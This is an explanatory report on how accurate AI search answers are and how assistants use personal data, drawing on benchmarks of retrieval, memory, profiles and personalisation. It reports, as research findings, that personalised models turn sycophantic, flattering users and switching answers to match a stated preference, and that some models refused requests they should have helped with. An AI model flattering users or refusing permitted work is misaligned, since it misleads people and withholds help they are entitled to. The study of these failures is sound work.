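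More recently, the start-up Oumi checked AI Overviews for the New York Times, using 4,326 searches based on SimpleQA, a standard set of short factual questions. The overviews were correct 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google upgraded the underlying model from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* notes that nobody measured how often people would have found the right answer in the ordinary results. Google has since moved to Gemini 4, so the 91% figure is out of date.

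The firm Artificial Analysis tests whether models guess when they don't know a fact. Its AA-Omniscience test covers subjects such as law, health and business, and measures the model's own knowledge. It is not a test of search, because an assistant with web access could look up many of the answers. The firm defines the hallucination rate as

incorrect answers / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

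The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model either gets wrong or declines to answer. A model that answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, gets 15 wrong and declines 15 has a hallucination rate of 50%, although it answered only 15% of all the questions wrongly. A model that knows a great deal can therefore still have a high hallucination rate.

The rate varies widely among current models. At the start of November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) put it at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. In September, the firm had reported 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In November, it reported 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. The two Astra figures aren't directly comparable, because in October the firm removed questions that had become too easy.

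A model can give more right answers than its rivals and also more wrong ones. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the November page, at 68%, and a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and 11% hallucination rate imply that it got about 59% right and fewer than 5% wrong. Carbon may be the better choice for someone who won't check the answer, despite its lower accuracy. If the assistant has web access, the difference matters mainly when it doesn't search or finds nothing useful.

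People don't always get the benefit of what a model knows. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), three older models working alone identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of medical scenarios. Members of the public using the same models identified relevant conditions in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group who used a source of their own choice. The study, which had 1,298 participants, attributes the problem to the interaction between people and models. Medical records might supply details that a user leaves out, but an assistant could also ask the user for those details.

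### What usage figures measure

In October 2026, five months after Google reported a billion monthly users for AI Mode, its parent company, Alphabet, said that AI features were driving the fastest growth in search queries in five years. This shows that people are using AI search, but not that its answers are better. Queries increase when people ask follow-up questions out of interest, but also when they have to rephrase a question. In the SUV experiment, people needed fewer queries with the faster tool.

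People also keep using answers they don't fully trust, because a short summary is so easy to get. At a Tow Center panel reported by CJR (2026), Nick Hagar, a Northwestern University researcher who studies AI and news, said that people who ask chatbots about the news "know the answers they are getting are not perfect".

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, studied how AI answers affect people's ordinary searches. In January and February 2026, 1,065 Americans installed a browser extension for two weeks. For some of them, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the space. Over 95% noticed no change or weren't sure. On searches that triggered an overview, people clicked through to outside websites 0.38 times per search when they could see the overview and 0.61 times when the extension hid it.

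So people relied on the overviews, but those who lost them reported being just as satisfied with their searches and finding information just as easily. They also made as many searches as before. That seems inconsistent with Alphabet's statement about growth, although the growth may come from AI Mode or take longer than two weeks to appear. The researchers did not check whether anyone had found correct information.

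Agarwal and Sen sent a third group to AI Mode for every search. Many participants removed the extension, and some installed another to get the ordinary results back. This shows that people dislike having a familiar tool replaced, but it isn't evidence that AI Mode's answers were worse.

The right comparison for an assistant is also becoming harder to define. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) treats Google's ranked pages and its AI Overviews as separate search engines, although both appear on the same screen. Selker and Wu, in *Generative AI's aggregated knowledge versus web-based curated knowledge*, removed the AI answers from Google before comparing it with ChatGPT for product searches. Even participants who were sceptical of AI found the plain lists slower and less compelling. But few people now search with AI answers removed. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment,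 about 42% of searches triggered an AI Overview, so a study that lets its comparison group use Google as usual is partly comparing one AI answer with another.

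## How an assistant finds and uses personal data

The assistants in those experiments worked only from what people typed. An assistant with connected apps must first find a few useful items among years of email and photos. *Building Personal Intelligence*, a short overview from Google, outlines how the Gemini app does this, using the example of finding restaurants near the hotel on an upcoming trip. It names the main components but gives no accuracy figures.

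### From permission to answer

Before asking the assistant anything, the user gives it permission to use personal data by choosing which apps to connect. Google's help page *About personalization with Connected Apps* lists Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Docs, Chat and several other services under a single Workspace connection, so someone who wants Gemini to find a hotel confirmation in Gmail also lets it read their documents and chat messages. The permission extends to any data that reaches those apps later.

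When the request arrives, the software estimates whether personal data would help. According to Google's web page *Personal Intelligence*, the software considers the user's written instructions, past chats and connected apps. It skips the personal search for general questions, so it answers them faster. The words "my hotel" in the restaurant request make the decision easy. "Where should we eat in Lisbon?" is harder because the user may have a booking or may only be daydreaming. A wrong decision produces either a generic answer or one that includes irrelevant facts about the user. Google hasn't published how often this happens.

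Gemini then searches the user's data through tool calls, which are structured requests to another program. It looks for the trip in recent emails, and for past restaurant reservations that might show what the user likes. Google also mentions flight arrival times, saved places, photos, search queries and YouTube history. Gemini has to find the hotel's address before it can look for restaurants nearby, but the rest is much like an ordinary local search.

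The software selects and condenses what it has found and adds it to the request, then the model writes an answer. Gemini tries to show which personal sources it used, and the user can ask for them if it doesn't. This helps users catch errors, since someone who sees that the hotel came from a March email may remember cancelling that booking in April.

### Dense retrieval

A confirmation headed "Your stay at Harbour House, 12–14 June" may not contain the words "hotel" or "trip", so a search for those words could miss it. Dense retrieval avoids this problem by comparing meanings. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and is trained so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. A system can compute the vectors for a mailbox in advance, so when the user asks something, it only has to compute a vector for the search and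 find the emails whose vectors are closest to it.

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

cos(x, y) = x·y / (|x||y|)

The dot product x·y is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in the two vectors. The length |x| is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in x. Two vectors that point the same way have a cosine of 1, and two at right angles have a cosine of 0.

Real vectors contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, which have no simple meaning individually. Suppose a vector had only three, standing roughly for accommodation, travel and food. The search "hotel booking for upcoming trip" has the vector (6, 3, 2), whose length is 7.

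| Email | Vector | x·y | Product of lengths | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour House confirmation | (2, 2, 1) | 20 | 7 × 3 = 21 | 0.95 |
| Advertisement for city breaks | (4, 7, 4) | 53 | 7 × 9 = 63 | 0.84 |
| Receipt from a restaurant | (0, 3, 4) | 17 | 7 × 5 = 35 | 0.49 |

The confirmation ranks first. The advertisement has a much larger x·y, but only because its vector is longer, and dividing by the lengths corrects for that.

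The ranking is based only on similarity to the search, so an advertisement for hotels ranks close to a real booking, and a cancelled booking would rank about as high as a current one. The model then has to use dates and senders to tell these apart. The restaurant receipt comes last, though it may be the best evidence of what the family likes to eat, so Gemini needs a separate search for past meals.

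*According to Me* (Mei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this kind of search works on real personal data. It used 6,741 emails, 3,759 photos and 533 videos from about four years, with 1,038 questions written by people. A basic system retrieved ten items for each question. On average, those ten included 68.7% of the items needed, and the system's answers scored 51.0 out of 100. The same model scored 77.8 when it was given exactly the right items. More than half of the lost points therefore came from retrieval, and the rest came from mistakes the model made even with the right items.

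Questions that required about six items each were much harder. One such task was to add up the hotel costs of a trip when the bookings and final invoices disagreed. The system found only 38.1% of the relevant items and scored 16.3, compared with 47.3 when it was given all of them. It used a small model to answer, and GPT-5 scored 74.7 on the same questions when given the right items. Newer models should do better still, but they will also depend on the search to find the relevant items.

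The format of the stored items mattered too. Mei and colleagues described each item either in a sentence or in labelled fields for time, place, people and so on. The basic system scored 42.0 with sentences and 51.0 with labelled fields, although both held the same information.

### Why the assistant has to select

A model can use only what fits in its context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. Gemini 3, which powered the first version of Personal Intelligence, had a window of 1 million tokens, or word pieces. Google says a user's emails and photos alone often exceed this "by orders of magnitude".

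A rough estimate makes that plausible. Someone with 50,000 emails averaging 500 tokens has 25 million tokens of email. Mei and colleagues report that one model used about 2,500 tokens for a two-megapixel picture, so 20,000 such photos would add 50 million. Together, the emails and photos would fill the window 75 times.

Google's solution, which it calls context packing, is to select and condense personal data so that it fits. For the family's trip, the packed version might include the hotel's address, the dates, the arrival time, a few past reservations and a note that one child won't eat fish. That comes to a few hundred tokens. But condensing can remove important details, such as that the most expensive of those reservations was a work dinner.

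Selection would still be useful with a larger window, because irrelevant text can distract a model. For *To Memories and Beyond*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected photos and videos from seven people, along with the owners' notes on what each one showed and how they had felt. They used a language model to turn these records into conversations averaging 123,000 tokens per person, which is well within current limits. GPT-4.1-mini answered 72.6% of factual questions correctly when given a person's whole history, and 85.5% when given only the relevant conversations. Gemini 3 Flash improved much less, from 82.6% to 85.6%, so better models seem to be less easily distracted. Reading 75 million tokens to suggest a dinner would still be slow and expensive.

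### Four ways to know the user

An assistant can search the original records when the user asks a question, or it can read them earlier and keep a shorter version. Current products and prototypes use four main designs.

| Design | What it reads | What it keeps | When it reads | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live retrieval from connected apps | Emails, photos, files and other records | A search index, with the originals still in their apps | When the user asks | Searching: it misses an item or finds an outdated one |
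| Saved memory of past chats | What the user has told the assistant | Short notes | During chats or afterwards | Note-taking: it omits a detail or keeps an old one |
| Written profile | The user's instructions, or a history that software summarises | A list of facts and preferences | When the user or the software updates it | Summarising: it treats a passing interest as a lasting one |
| Continuous observation of the screen | Whatever appears on the screen | Summaries or inferences | Whenever it is running | Inferring: it mistakes what someone looked at for what they want |

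Live retrieval is the only one of these that can reliably find the hotel if the user booked it by email and never mentioned it to the assistant. A saved memory contains the hotel only if it came up in a chat. A profile probably omits it, since a weekend booking is not a lasting fact about the user. Screen observation would record the booking if the user made it on the computer being observed, but not if they made it on their phone.

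ChatGPT's memory shows how hard it is to keep good notes. OpenAI compares using its original saved memories to "talking to someone who took a few notes" and forgot everything else. Those notes also went out of date. In April 2025 the company added what it calls dreaming, a background process that draws on the whole chat history to write and organise memories. By July, the updating that Gangwar describes should change a note that the family is going to Lisbon in June into a note that they have been.

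The simplest profile is one the user writes. Gemini accepts standing instructions and can store stated interests. This gives the user the most control over what the profile contains, but limits it to what they think to write down, and few people would list a liking for ice-cream parlours. Software can instead write the profile from a person's history. Zhou and colleagues built a system that compares each new fact with those already in the profile and marks it as new, a duplicate, an update or a conflict. It then gives more weight to preferences the person has mentioned often, over a long period and recently. This helps when the history contains conflicting evidence, such as a vegan diet two years ago and a trip to a barbecue last week.

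Their results suggest which kinds of question need the original records. The figures below are for GPT-4.1-mini. In the preference test, the model had to rank several options as the person would.

| What the model received | Approximate tokens | Factual questions | Preference ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history | 123,000 | 72.6 | 57.9 |
| Saved memories (three systems) | 1,000–1,700 | 46.8–69.4 | 56.8–59.2 |
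| Weighted profile with retrieved events | 6,000 | Not tested | 61.4 |

Short notes left out facts, which lost one system more than a third of its correct answers, but they made almost no difference to the preference rankings. For the restaurant request, Gemini would then have to look up the hotel but could take the family's tastes from a page of notes. The evidence is limited, with only seven participants, and none of the preference scores is good. The researchers used Kendall's tau, which compares the number of pairs of options in the right order with the number in the wrong order. If they converted it to a 100-point scale in the usual way, guessing would score 50. The similar scores may mean that short notes are enough, or that the model couldn't make much use of the full history either.

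Google's Gemini combines several of these designs. It searches connected apps, uses past chats, follows written instructions and draws conclusions in advance. Google says it uses connected data to create "personal insights" about users and the people around them. Depending on the settings, it can match a user's face in photos with places and times to infer interests and relationships. Google also warns that changes to data in a connected app may take days to affect Gemini. A family that switched hotels yesterday could still get suggestions near the old one.

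### Learning from the screen

Screen observation collects the most data of the four designs. OpenAI offers a version for its Codex app, which is mainly for programming. *Chronicle*, OpenAI's documentation for the feature, says the software captures the screen and periodically has Codex summarise recent activity into memories. Codex may receive selected screenshots, text extracted from them, times and file locations. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now watches your screen to remember what you're working on* reports that this means people don't have to explain their projects and tools each time they start a task.

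*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype that builds a general user model, or GUM. A GUM is a collection of plain statements about a person, each with a confidence score. If a wedding invitation appears on the screen, the system might record that the user has been invited to a wedding, with a confidence of 1.0. It might also record that the user needs to buy or rent a suit, with a confidence of 0.4, since nobody has said so.

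The system builds this collection in five steps:

1. **Observe.** A vision model converts screenshots into a text account of what the user saw and did. The system can also take in emails, notifications and other text.
2. **Audit.** A language model checks each observation against the norms of contextual integrity. It should block a banking password, for example.
3. **Propose.** The model explains what the observation suggests about the user, writes a statement, and rates both its confidence and how quickly the statement will go out of date.
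4. **Retrieve.** The system looks for related statements that it already holds. It uses BM25, a keyword method that gives more weight to rare words, and then a language model removes the unrelated results. The researchers chose this for speed and note that dense retrieval would also work.
5. **Revise.** The model rewrites older statements in light of the new evidence. In one of the paper's examples, two observations with a confidence of 6 out of 10 combine into the statement that the user "is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", with a confidence of 10.

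The researchers tested the accuracy of these statements on email instead of screenshots. Eighteen people, most of them from a university, each supplied the last 200 emails from their main Gmail inbox. The system processed the emails in order using Llama 3.3, an open model that is now well behind the best. Each participant then judged 30 statements as true or false, ten from the full system and ten from each of two reduced versions, and said which they preferred.

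| Version | Statements judged true | Preferred in comparisons | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 76.15% | 61.8% | 0.17 |
| Without retrieval | 73.28% | 46.3% | 0.36 |
| Without retrieval or revision | 74.41% | 42.0% | No confidence scores |

The differences in accuracy could be due to chance, but participants clearly preferred the full system's statements. The Brier score measures how closely the confidence scores matched whether the statements were true. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, so lower is better.

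Shaikh and colleagues describe the full system as well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matched how often it was right. But 76% of the statements were true, and a system that gave every statement a confidence of 0.76 would score about 0.18, so the full system's score of 0.17 is only slightly better. Most of its error came from underconfidence, which is safer than overconfidence. Participants judged all the statements with the highest confidence to be true, so an assistant that acted only on those would have made few mistakes in this group.

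Vague statements are also more likely to be accurate. One participant marked as correct the statement that they value "their privacy", which almost anybody would accept. One participant praised the system as a replacement for zodiac signs, but people also tend to find horoscopes accurate. The study would have been more convincing if participants had also rated statements from somebody else's inbox without knowing it, which would have shown how many of the statements were specific to them.

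The system could also make mistakes at the first step by treating everything in a participant's inbox as evidence about them. It inferred one participant's interests from a phishing email, with fairly high confidence. Participants flagged seven of the full system's 180 statements as privacy violations that the audit had missed, including some that named friends.

In a second study, five people ran the system on their own computers for five days, with an assistant that offered help unprompted. Participants judged 79% of the statements about them to be true, but the Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 from giving every statement a 50% probability.

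The assistant relied on the same kind of estimate to decide when to interrupt. Let P be the probability that a suggestion is useful, B the benefit if it is, F the cost of an unwanted suggestion and M the cost of missing a useful one. The assistant should speak up when P·B − (1 − P)·F is greater than −P·M, which simplifies to

P > F / (B + F + M)

If B is 4, F is 3 and M is 1, the assistant should interrupt when P is above 0.375. A language model estimated all four values, so the quality of the rule depended on those estimates. Participants rated a quarter of the suggestions as strong or excellent. The best was a moving plan that accounted for one person's budget, roommate and moving date, even though half of the conversation with the roommate wasn't in English. The participant would have had to type a lot to give an ordinary chatbot the same information.

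## What personal data adds to answers and where it makes them worse

That moving plan was only one good suggestion. To measure how much personal data usually adds, researchers give the same task to systems with different amounts of data about the user and compare the answers. Personal data usually improves the scores, though often by less than a better model or better public research would. It also introduces errors that a system without it wouldn't make.

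### Content quality and personal fit

*Personalized Deep Research* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test so far of whether an assistant needs private data. Deep research systems run many searches and then write a long report. The researchers built one, called PDR, that creates a profile from a person's documents, uses it to break a task into smaller questions, and then searches both the documents and a public source. They compared PDR with simpler systems and with four commercial deep research agents, which had no access to the documents.

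In one task, the systems wrote the abstract of a scientific paper from its title and a few keywords. In another, they expanded a summary into a long Reddit post. Each task used the past writing of 20 people as private data. An AI grader compared each result with what the person had written and marked it out of 10. In the table, "content" is the mark for correct and complete information, and "fit" is the mark for topics and examples that suit the person.

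| System | Abstracts: content | Abstracts: fit | Reddit posts: content | Reddit posts: fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 4.55 | 4.81 | 3.88 | 4.37 |
| Public search | 4.60 | 5.25 | 3.89 | 4.86 |
| Public search with a profile | 5.28 | 5.38 | 4.43 | 5.32 |
| Search of private documents only | 4.78 | 6.04 | 4.48 | 5.78 |
| PDR | 5.82 | 7.82 | 5.24 | 6.29 |
| Gemini's research agent | 6.10 | 5.20 | 5.93 | 5.35 |
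| Grok's research agent | 5.40 | 5.00 | 6.26 | 6.18 |

On the abstracts, PDR scored 2.57 points higher for fit and 1.22 higher for content than public search alone. But Gemini's agent wrote more complete abstracts than PDR without seeing any private documents. On the Reddit posts, Grok's agent scored one point higher than PDR for content and 0.11 lower for fit. Good public research therefore worked nearly as well there as private data.

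Adding a profile to public search hardly changed the fit of the abstracts, while searching the documents themselves improved it noticeably. The benefit also depends on the task. In a smaller test with five newsletter writers, the commercial agents scored 8.7 to 9.2 for content but only 4.0 to 4.4 for fit, so personal data had a lot of room to improve the fit. In a similar test with speeches, a model with no search and no personal data already scored 7.85 for fit.

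These tasks suit private data unusually well because the aim was to reproduce what one person had written. An author's earlier papers often cover the same subject as the next one, so some of the gain in fit may come from extra facts rather than from knowing the author's preferences. The public source was a fixed copy of Wikipedia, a poor substitute for the live web. DeepSeek R1 both wrote PDR's answers and graded them. Even with these advantages, PDR didn't have the best content score on either task, so the experiment supports only the weak form of the claim.

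*Towards Personalized Deep Research* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested requests closer to ordinary advice. For its benchmark, PDR-Bench, 25 volunteers filled in detailed profiles covering their work, family, health, finances and habits. The researchers matched each of 50 tasks with five of these people, and used 150 of the 250 combinations in their main experiments. A system received the task alone, with a record of the person's phone activity, or with the written profile.

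An AI grader scored how well each report served the person's goals, suited their knowledge and interests, matched their preferred style, and helped them act. It also decided how much each of these should count for that person and task. With weights of 0.16, 0.39, 0.33 and 0.12, for example, scores of 5, 6, 7 and 5 would give

0.16 × 5 + 0.39 × 6 + 0.33 × 7 + 0.12 × 5 = 6.05

The ten systems scored an average of 4.57 when given only the task, 4.90 with the phone record and 5.18 with the profile. The phone record gave about half the benefit of the profile, and two systems did slightly worse with it than with no personal information. It also cost more to process. A report from OAgents, an open-source agent, cost an average of $1.60 for the task alone, $1.70 with the profile and $3.00 with the phone record. The choice of system mattered more than the personal data. OAgents scored 6.17 when given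 only the task, higher than any of the three commercial agents scored with the profile.

This gives some support to Weinberg's side, because descriptions that people wrote themselves helped more than records of what they had done. But the profiles were far longer than the two or three sentences someone might add to a question. The grader also based its marking criteria on those profiles, which gave an advantage to systems that had read them. Annotators assembled the artificial phone records from material that clearly pointed to each person's traits, whereas much of what is on a real phone reveals very little.

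One of the tasks was to write a three-month marathon training plan for a beginner. For a supply-chain manager who often travels for work, the personalised report suggested hotel gyms, which would let the manager train while travelling. For a clinical psychology student, it suggested running as a form of mindfulness practice, though the student may only want to know how far to run each day.

### A few useful records among hundreds

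Records of what people do can help more when a model receives the right ones. In *LUNAR*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) generated 143,008 app records covering 12 weeks of clothing, food, housing and travel for 150 synthetic users. They modelled the records on anonymised logs from a large commercial service, then removed the real entries. They tested 19 models on 300 questions. An AI grader scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how much of the relevant personal information it covered and how well it used that information.

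| What the model received | Average of 19 models | Kimi-K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the relevant records | 3.44 | 4.07 |
| The full 12 weeks | 3.05 | 3.83 |
| Records found by a search | 2.76 | 3.15 |
| Notes condensed from the records | 2.55 | 2.97 |

Each user had about 950 records, and every model did better with only the few relevant ones than with all of them. A further test used 58 questions that each had exactly four relevant records, supplied one at a time. The strongest models gained most from the first record and less from each one after that. Most of someone's history therefore contributes nothing to a given answer, which is a good reason to keep access narrow. But software still has to search the whole history for the useful records, and in this test it often missed them.

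The results also give some support to Google's case for connecting several apps. On questions that needed records from more than one area of life, Kimi-K2.6 scored 4.14 with records from all the relevant areas and 3.11 with records from only one.

LUNAR can't show how often personal data is useful, because the researchers designed every question to benefit from it. They began with a generic answer, worked out what personal information could improve it, and found or created records containing that information. A high score means that a model used those records well, not that a real person would have preferred the answer.

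Zhang and colleagues also graded the answers for privacy, deducting marks if an answer summarised the user's habits at length, quoted exact times and places, brought up unrelated activities or speculated about the user's personality. The models that personalised most tended to score lower on privacy. Gemini Flash had the highest personalisation score with the full history, but it was one of four models that personalised well and protected privacy poorly. Six models, including Kimi-K2.6 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, scored above the midpoint on both measures, so an assistant can personalise well without being intrusive, for example by suggesting a restaurant that serves dinner early without mentioning the children's bedtimes.

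This privacy score covers only what appears in the answers shown to the user. Every model processed the full 12 weeks of data, so a company would hold the same amount of data whether its model scored well or poorly.

### Learning from people's ratings

AI graders decided which answers suited a person in *Personalized Deep Research*, PDR-Bench and LUNAR, but Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked the people themselves in *PRISM-X*. They brought back 530 participants from 52 countries who had rated chatbot answers two years earlier, and used those ratings to personalise a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, by fine-tuning it (training it further). The experiment didn't involve access to anyone's email or files.

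Each participant talked to four versions of the model without knowing which was which. One was the original model. Another had a written description of the participant in its instructions. The researchers fine-tuned a third on everybody's ratings together. They trained the fourth on the same ratings, but it also learned a small set of numbers for each person, which it used to adapt its answers to that person.

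| Version | First response chosen as best | Rating after the conversation, compared with the original (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned for the individual | 31.8% | +5.78 |
| Fine-tuned on everybody's ratings | 28.5% | +4.33 |
| Original model | 22.0% | 0 |
| Description of the user in the instructions | 17.7% | −3.61 |

Three-quarters of the improvement in ratings came from learning what people in general like. The additional benefit of adapting to each individual was statistically significant on the 100-point scale but not when participants ranked the four versions. Similarly, Teevan and colleagues found that a better shared ranking of search results offered about 60% of the possible gain.

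The model given a written description of the user did worse than the model given no information about the user. Much of the gap arose because its answers were shorter and participants preferred longer ones. Some participants saw a larger, 70-billion-parameter model in this condition, but even that model is far less capable than current commercial assistants, which may make better use of a description.

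Fine-tuning also made the model more sycophantic, so it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. Participants rated sycophantic answers higher, although specific, concrete advice raised ratings more. A company that uses ratings to personalise its assistant may therefore teach it to please people instead of helping them.

### Over-personalisation

An assistant over-personalises when it lets an irrelevant fact about the user shape its answer. Google warns that Personal Intelligence can make errors of this kind. One is tunnel vision, where the assistant gives a single interest too much weight. A coffee lover who asks for a three-day plan for Rome might get a tour of its cafés. The assistant can also mistake a relative's tastes for the user's, so that a parent who buys ballet tickets for a daughter gets ballet recommendations. It may treat a returned purchase as something the user owns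 and likes, because the receipt is still in the mailbox. And it can miss a change in the user's life, such as a divorce, and keep suggesting holidays for two.

In each of these cases the record is genuine, but the assistant draws the wrong conclusion from it. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 13 models ignore personal context that doesn't help. The models received a profile of the user, memories of past chats, both or neither. The profiles listed ten attributes, including age, marital status, economic status and mental health.

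The researchers measured three possible problems. For questions with the same answer for everyone, an AI grader checked whether the model brought in irrelevant personal details. For requests for advice, they calculated

useful-item recall = useful options included in the answer / all options useful to that person

Finally, they tested for sycophancy using Reddit posts by people who were clearly in the wrong, and questions on which the user already had a preference. The table shows averages across the 13 models, and higher numbers are better.

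| What the model received | Free of irrelevant details | Useful options included | Free of sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 100 | 81 | 87 |
| Memories of past chats | 95 | 55 | 67 |
| Profile | 51 | 43 | 31 |
| Profile and memories | 54 | 40 | 25 |

Profiles caused far more irrelevant personalisation than memories did. One likely reason is that the profile was always present, whereas the system retrieved memories only when a separate step classified the question as one where they might help. The models also differed widely. With a profile, GPT-5.4-mini scored 97 for avoiding irrelevant details and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 11, so having the data doesn't inevitably lead to over-personalisation.

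On standard tests of reasoning and knowledge, adding a profile reduced the models' accuracy by up to 4.3%. An irrelevant detail was therefore more likely to clutter an answer than to make it wrong. Telling Claude Haiku 4.5 to consider first whether it needed the personal information raised its score for avoiding irrelevant details from 16 to 91, but raised its share of useful options only from 31 to 39.

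Sycophancy is more worrying because the user may not notice it. When the researchers reversed the preference in a user's profile, 94.8% of the tested answers switched to the opposite side. Someone who wants a recommendation may welcome that, but someone checking whether their own view is right needs an answer that doesn't depend on that view.

The researchers made the tests deliberately difficult by choosing past conversations that were likely to make a model personalise its answers, and many of the questions didn't need personal data. The results therefore show what can go wrong, but not how often it does in ordinary use. The measure of useful options also penalises short answers. If ten restaurants would suit a family, a reply that lists the best four scores 40%, even though the family may prefer a shorter list. People who rated the answers didn't find them less useful in proportion to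 the drop in scores.

### Missing and outdated information

Models can also overlook personal information that should change an answer. *P-ContextBench* (Brown, Bari and colleagues, 2026) contains 4,810 tests and 100 synthetic people, each with a life story, friends, messages and a calendar. The messages and calendar entries hint at facts without stating them, so regular visits to a pharmacy might be the only sign of an illness. Each model received a person's complete records, so a failed search can't explain its mistakes.

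Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest model in the study, scored 75.5%, but it earned full marks in all three attempts on only 34.7% of the tests. Four cheaper models averaged between 48% and 62%.

| Task | Sonnet 4.6: average score | Sonnet 4.6: full marks in all three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Find a fact in one app | 94.8% | 84.9% |
| Combine evidence from two apps | 86.0% | 59.1% |
| Keep track of a change | 72.9% | 30.8% |
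| Infer a motive or pattern | 74.5% | 32.4% |
| Respond to a request that conflicts with the user's circumstances | 64.2% | 4.8% |

Brown and colleagues describe the difference between the two columns as a reliability problem. Some of the difference comes from the scoring, because an incomplete answer earns partial credit towards the average but never counts as full marks, even if the model repeats it word for word. Still, an assistant that is good at looking up bookings may be much less dependable when it has to act on information about someone's life.

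In 81% of mistakes about changes in a person's situation, the model left out part of the current situation. It got the situation wrong or used old information in only 10%. One person, for example, had considered moving to an apartment but now planned to stay at home and install grab bars. A sample answer recognised the new plan but missed two of the facts behind it. When models had to infer a motive or pattern, 65% of failures involved a missing fact. In another 29%, the model mentioned relevant evidence but drew no adequate conclusion from it.

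Google's concern about missed life changes looks partly solvable, since the models usually detected a change when the records contained evidence of it. But a real mailbox may contain no such evidence, and a better model can't fix that. Someone can separate from a partner months before any email mentions it.

The researchers also added messages about other people's circumstances to see whether the models would confuse them with the user's. Accuracy on the three hardest tasks fell only slightly, from 50.0% to 49.7%. Assistants may therefore be less likely to mistake a relative's tastes for the user's in conversations that make clear who is who than in receipts and photos, which often don't.

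Models had the most trouble with requests that conflicted with the user's circumstances. In one test, a user who feels fine asks whether to skip "the little pill" for a couple of days. The assistant has to work out from the records what the pill is for, advise against skipping it and suggest asking the doctor. In 38% of failures on such requests, the model didn't properly recognise the relevant constraint. In 14% it refused something it should have helped with, and in 9% it went beyond what was safe. Newer models will probably make fewer of these errors, but the errors matter more as assistants begin to book, buy and send things for users.

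### Filter bubbles

An assistant could create a stronger filter bubble than a search engine because it may give one answer and leave out everything else. A page of search results shows several sources even when personal data affects their order.

In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) examined how answers differ between real accounts. They asked 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States to paste the same 13 prompts into their own accounts, then compared the replies with those the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, gave without any information about a user.

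Nine of the prompts each asked for five recommendations, such as films, restaurants or companies. Without user information, replies to the companies question included Tesla 93% of the time and Patagonia 91%. In people's own accounts, those figures fell to 35% and 37%. The lists for all the other questions in this group also varied more between real accounts.

An assistant without personal data can therefore be quite repetitive, which supports Liz Reid's argument that unpersonalised results look the same. But personalisation can increase variety across users while narrowing what each one sees. Suppose an assistant recommends the same five companies, drawn from several industries, to everyone. It then gets data showing that half its users work in energy and half in fashion, and gives each group five companies from its own industry. The assistant now recommends ten companies instead of five,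 but each user sees only one industry.

Something other than personal data may also explain some of the difference. The researchers compared replies in the ChatGPT and Gemini apps with replies from direct access to the models, and an app can add its own instructions. Hannak and colleagues used control accounts in their study of Google to guard against this kind of error.

Varied answers are less useful when a question has one right answer. Across people's accounts, the replies to one multiple-choice medical question included all four options. Wang, Ho and Koyejo chose questions on which the models were already inconsistent, so answers to most factual questions would vary less. However, in a separate test with simulated users, Gemini 2.0 Flash consistently scored lower on 514 knowledge questions when it had a user's history or profile than when it had neither.

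*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* provides the best evidence that personalization narrows the answers an individual gets. Giving models a user's profile and memories roughly halved the share of useful options they included. The omissions depended partly on attributes such as gender, age and physical health, and some followed social stereotypes. Users can't easily notice this, because nothing in the answer indicates what is missing.

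There is also some evidence of a feedback loop. In the *PRISM-X* conversations, when the model was more sycophantic in one turn, the person tended to be slightly more agreeable in the next, and the model then became more sycophantic. The effects were small and the conversations lasted only a few minutes. None of these experiments followed people for months to see whether a personalised assistant changed what they knew or believed. There is fairly strong evidence that a profile can slant an answer, but much weaker evidence that people end up in a bubble as a result. People still read other things, talk to other people and can ask the assistant for the opposing view.

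### What simulated users and AI graders cannot show

Simulated users are cheap and don't expose anyone's private data. Kirk and colleagues tested how well simulated users represent real people by repeating their experiment with GPT-4o simulating each participant. They gave GPT-4o the participant's demographic details, a description of their values and their own account of how they wanted an AI to behave.

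On average, the simulated users ranked the four versions of the model in the same order as the real participants, but they were much worse at predicting individual preferences. After holding its own conversations, the simulated user chose the same favourite as the real person in 32.3% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing. This rose to 40.1% when it read the person's actual conversations. People aren't perfectly consistent either, but the version they rated highest was also the one they ranked first 68.8% of the time.

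The simulated users also chose the first of the four conversations in their instructions as the best 44.9% of the time and the last only 7.2% of the time, although the order was random. They wrote polished messages and tended to discuss general topics such as remote work and universal basic income, while real participants wrote more casually and raised subjects such as abortion and immigration. GPT-4o is now an old model, and better simulation methods exist. But an experiment that gets the average right and individuals wrong has limited value for personalisation, which aims to find out what suits one person.

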